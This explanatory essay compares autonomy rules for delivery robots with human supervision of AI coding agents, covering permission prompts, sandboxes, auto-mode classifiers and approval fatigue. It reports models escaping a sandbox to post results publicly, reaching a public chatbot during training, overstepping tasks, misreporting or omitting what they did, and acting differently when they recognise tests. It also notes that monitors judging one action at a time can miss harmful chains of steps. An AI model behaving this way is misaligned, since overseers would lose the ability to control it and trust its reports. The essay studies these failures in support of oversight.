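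The suspension moved Cruise back a stage. The company kept its permit to test with safety drivers, so it could still gather evidence. One crash had revealed a dangerous behaviour that every car with the same software might repeat, and regulators could no longer rely on Cruise to report the next one. The DMV therefore didn't need to prove that Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers do, which would have taken far more miles.

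### A rule for lowering autonomy

A company should decide when it will bring supervision back before it takes supervision away. Afterwards, it will have customers waiting and fewer supervisors, and each warning sign will be easier to explain away. Competence-aware systems need such a rule too, because they only ever add levels of autonomy. For the delivery robot, the rule might look like this:

| What happens | Immediate response | What restores the old level |
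|---|---|---|
| The robot hits a person | All robots with that software need approval at every crossing | The company finds the cause, fixes it and passes an outside review |
| Near misses exceed a set limit | Approval at the type of crosswalk involved | A set number of supervised crossings with no similar event |
| An update changes how the robot crosses | Approval at a sample of difficult crosswalks | Results at least as good as the old version's at the same places |
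| The robot starts work on a new campus | Approval at every crossing | Enough clean crossings there, counting part of the old record |
| Crash or near-miss data stop arriving | Approval at every crossing | The data return and the company checks what it missed |

Choosing a limit requires calculating how often it would catch a real increase and how often it would cause a false alarm. Suppose the fleet normally has four near misses a month, and the company brings back approvals if there are ten or more in a month. If the robots haven't changed, the fleet would reach that limit by chance in fewer than one month in 100. But if the true rate doubled, it would reach the limit in only 28% of months. A limit of eight would catch a doubling in 55% of months, with a false alarm about once every 20 months. If a false alarm only means a few weeks of extra approvals, the lower limit is better.

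It should take less evidence to lower a robot's autonomy than to raise it, because returning to human approvals unnecessarily wastes staff time, but delaying a necessary return can kill someone. Whoever makes the decision shouldn't also be responsible for meeting delivery targets, and should be able to act before anyone has established the cause of the problem.

The rule also depends on having enough people to approve the crossings. If 1,000 robots each cross 20 roads a day and an approval takes 30 seconds, approving every crossing takes about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts with no breaks. A company that cut its supervisors to five would have to park about three quarters of its robots, and it should plan for that before making the cuts.

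## Do these methods work for AI agents on computers?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run programs, edit files and send messages. Most of the public evidence about supervising agents comes from two that write software, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Like the delivery robot, they can do much of their work alone but sometimes need a person's help, for example when a request is vague or a system requires a password they don't have.

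### How people limit what an agent may do

Developers control agents in several ways:

- A *permission prompt* stops the agent before an action and asks the user to allow it.
- A *sandbox* is a closed-off part of a computer. The agent can work freely inside it but can't reach other files or the internet without permission.
- *Automatic approval* leaves the decision to software, which may follow fixed rules or use a second AI model.
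- *Review afterwards* lets the agent finish before a person checks the changes and undoes any they reject.

The delivery robot's four levels of autonomy fit software agents fairly well.

| Level | Coding agent |
|---|---|
| No autonomy | It suggests commands and a person runs them |
| Verified | It asks before each command |
| Supervised | It works while the user watches and can interrupt |
| Unsupervised | It works with nobody watching |

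Automatic approval is like verified autonomy, except that a program replaces the person. A sandbox is more like a permanent limit, such as a ban on automated driving in school zones. Reviewing actions afterwards has no real equivalent in driving, because nobody can undo a collision.

Users can change the level at any time, so *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of agents on the market, gives Claude Code a range from Level 1 to Level 4.

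Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user by default before running a command or editing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an AI classifier would make most of these decisions on several subscription plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions start in auto mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic said it would extend auto mode to most of its other apps.

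Auto mode withdraws supervision from a very wide range of actions at once. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. That figure is weak evidence that the agent has improved, because the main change is in who approves its actions.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people supervised agents before this change. It used 998,481 actions by customers' agents and, separately, Claude Code sessions, including 500,000 sessions in one analysis. A *turn* is the work the agent does before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

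| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and watch the agent, intervening when necessary. The simulated delivery robot went through a similar stage, when requests for approval fell but people spent more time watching.

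The interruptions don't prove that experienced users watch carefully. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. The study doesn't measure how many harmful actions users missed.

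Heavy users may also have been different from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Automatic approval passed 40% at 750 sessions, and anyone who had reached that many by publication must have averaged about five a day.

Claude Code also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that it can recognise some difficult situations, but Anthropic warns that it may not be asking at the right moments. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. As with the robot arms, a falling intervention rate is stronger evidence of improvement when success also rises.

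All of this data comes from one company studying its own product. Claude judged how difficult the tasks were and whether they succeeded, and the researchers couldn't check the conversations by hand because of privacy rules. Claude estimated that 73% of the customers' actions had some human involvement. Anthropic treats this as an upper limit because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in the sample.

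### Approval fatigue

People who see too many permission prompts may start to approve them without reading, which developers call *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and by August 2026 Anthropic put it at 97%.

A high approval rate isn't proof of carelessness. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them.

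Anthropic measured how often people miss a dangerous approval prompt in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

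The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A careful engineer with a live database would probably do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favour auto mode. But the stakes were equally low early and late in a session, so low stakes don't easily explain why the testers got worse. The decline fits the research on complacency and rare targets.

These results are a problem for any system that uses human approvals to learn when it can act alone. In the town simulation by Basich and colleagues, the software gate could allow unsupervised driving once the chance of an override fell below 15%. If these testers were the supervisors, the same gate would let an agent run the dangerous commands unsupervised.

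### How often do automatic approvers fail?

Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode asks the user to decide. If the agent is running where it can't reach a user, the program ends instead.

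Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) then gave it a harder test, with 253 actions that followed deliberately ambiguous requests.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's real cases | 17% | 0.4% |
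| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81% | – |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier checked | 70% | 32% |

The 17% is about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The much higher rates in the other test don't contradict it, because that test's requests were chosen to be difficult and over a third of the actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allowed without checking. However, ambiguous requests are where users most need a second opinion. Anthropic found that the classifier usually recognised the danger in the cases it missed, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

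Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the classifier missed 7% of simulated attacks, down from 12%.

Another problem is that people can't always tell from a command's text what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that deletes only temporary files in one project but also deletes the source code in another. The paper's system, Caper, first runs the command in a sandbox and shows a second AI model what changed. If that model rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state.

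Wu and colleagues compared Caper with auto mode's classifier inside Claude Code, using the same substitute model for both. On tasks with harm hidden in a tool, the share that ended in harm fell from 62.7% with the classifier to 6.9% with Caper. On a broader set of 682 tasks, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The tests didn't include an attacker who knew about Caper and tried to get around it.

Rehearsing actions in a sandbox gives computer agents an advantage over robots. A delivery robot can't try crossing a road, see whether a van hits it, and then undo the attempt. But rehearsal works only while its effects stay in the sandbox. Wu and colleagues also tested a system that lets the agent undo changes afterwards. Harm occurred in 21.2% of the broader tasks, about the same as the 19.7% without any approval, partly because some actions, such as sending a password, can't be undone.

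### OpenAI withdraws autonomy and restores some of it

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI was letting staff use it under monitoring. Earlier models usually went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

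In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on an internal channel. The model got past the sandbox's restrictions and submitted them to a public website, as the benchmark's general instructions required. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

OpenAI's existing tests hadn't revealed this behaviour. Its controls also judged actions one at a time, and a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would approve. OpenAI responded in stages:

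1. It paused internal use of the model.
2. It turned the incidents into new tests.
3. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks.
4. It added a monitor that follows the whole course of the work and can pause it and alert the user.
5. It replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards.
6. It restored limited access and kept monitoring.

This is close to the rule suggested for the delivery robot, where a serious event lowers autonomy at once and new evidence restores it. But the published evidence is thin. OpenAI says the safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, but it gives no rate. It also says the actions they missed were all of low severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, although a monitor that couldn't detect some kinds of circumvention could produce the same record.

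The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research later found such weaknesses when they examined OpenAI's internal system in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One flaw could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

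### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization or on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026: *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it went beyond its task without checking back, and in some it didn't accurately disclose its actions. The two failings are worse together, because a user who reviews the work afterwards may start from the agent's own report.

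Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off in which a model that gives up less easily finishes more difficult tasks but may also be slower to stop when it isn't allowed to do something.

Mint also reports an incident on 20 September in which a different model reached a public chatbot during training, although it was supposed to be offline. The monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the training run didn't stop until about two and a half hours later. As with cars, someone still has to take control after the alarm, and an agent that takes one action every five seconds could take 1,800 actions in that time.

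OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October after tightening security and cutting off internet access. Later that month it released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI says this model is more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and to report problems honestly (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026).

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Its safety documentation shows mixed progress. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the new models more often omit obstacles from reports on their work, and OpenAI is investigating why. OpenAI has also built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. If it works well, it could shorten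 the delay between an alert and a stop.

### When an agent can recognise a test

A clean record is useful evidence only if the machine behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that didn't, because their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only then. Engineers designed the software to do this, but an AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

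Suppose an agent oversteps its authority in one ordinary task in 100, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. In 1,000 test tasks, it would fail to recognise only about 100, so it has a 37% chance of a perfect record. If it couldn't recognise tests, the chance would be about 1 in 23,000. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean tests would suggest a failure rate below 3 in 1,000, but only about 100 of these tests could reveal a failure, so the limit should be 3 in 100. If the agent recognises every test, more tests of this kind provide no information about how often it oversteps in ordinary tasks.

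In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published experiments on training models not to act covertly. In tests, the training cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from about 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this belief reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use. Infobae has since reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations.

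More realistic tests should help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an exercise that forecasts misbehaviour by simulating deployment on the company's internal coding traffic. Companies can also compare how often an agent oversteps in tests and in monitored real work, though an agent may notice the monitoring too. A sandbox with no internet access adds useful protection that doesn't depend on the agent behaving well, as long as the sandbox has no flaws the agent can exploit.

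### Which methods carry over from robots?

Setting autonomy separately for each kind of action works well for software, where a user can let an agent read files freely but require approval to delete them. Expanding access in stages also works well. Planted faults may work even better than they do for robots, because a company can safely show someone a fake prompt, as Anthropic did with its testers.

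Methods that learn from similar situations need a new way to measure similarity for computer agents. A delivery robot crosses the same 40 roads every day, but a coding agent may get a task nobody has given it before. Two identically worded commands can also have opposite effects, so the comparison should include what each command would change. The same problem applies to the proofs that requests for help can become rarer over time.

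Staffing calculations have to allow for how fast agents act and how many copies run at once. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each take 100 actions an hour. If each action took 30 seconds to approve, approving them all would occupy 833 people. If the agent oversteps once in 10,000 actions, it does so ten times an hour, and the same fault can affect many users before anyone notices a pattern. Running many copies also produces evidence about an agent's behavior quickly, but companies replace models often. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the older model's record is only partial evidence about the newer one.

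Stopping isn't always a safe fallback either. If an agent is moving customer records between two databases, stopping halfway could leave some records in neither. Its designers should plan points where it can stop safely, or keep a backup copy of the data.

Finally, the person who approves an action has to understand it. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to check because people can run it and compare the results. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. A reviewer without that expertise can't act as the mentor the theorems assume, even if they read each request carefully.

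### The case against full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued in 2025 that companies shouldn't build fully autonomous agents. They define these as agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits people have set in advance. They argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, and that semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

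Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, which is a good argument against relying on constant prompts. It is a weak argument against human control in general, because people can also choose what an agent has access to, set the limits of its sandbox, and shut it down. OpenAI used this kind of control when it paused its model, and nobody had to judge thousands of separate commands to do it.

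Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, and says people should instead be able to intervene when it matters. This is compatible with rejecting full autonomy, as long as someone is watching and can act in time. That condition is hard to meet, since it took two and a half hours to stop OpenAI's training run. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.
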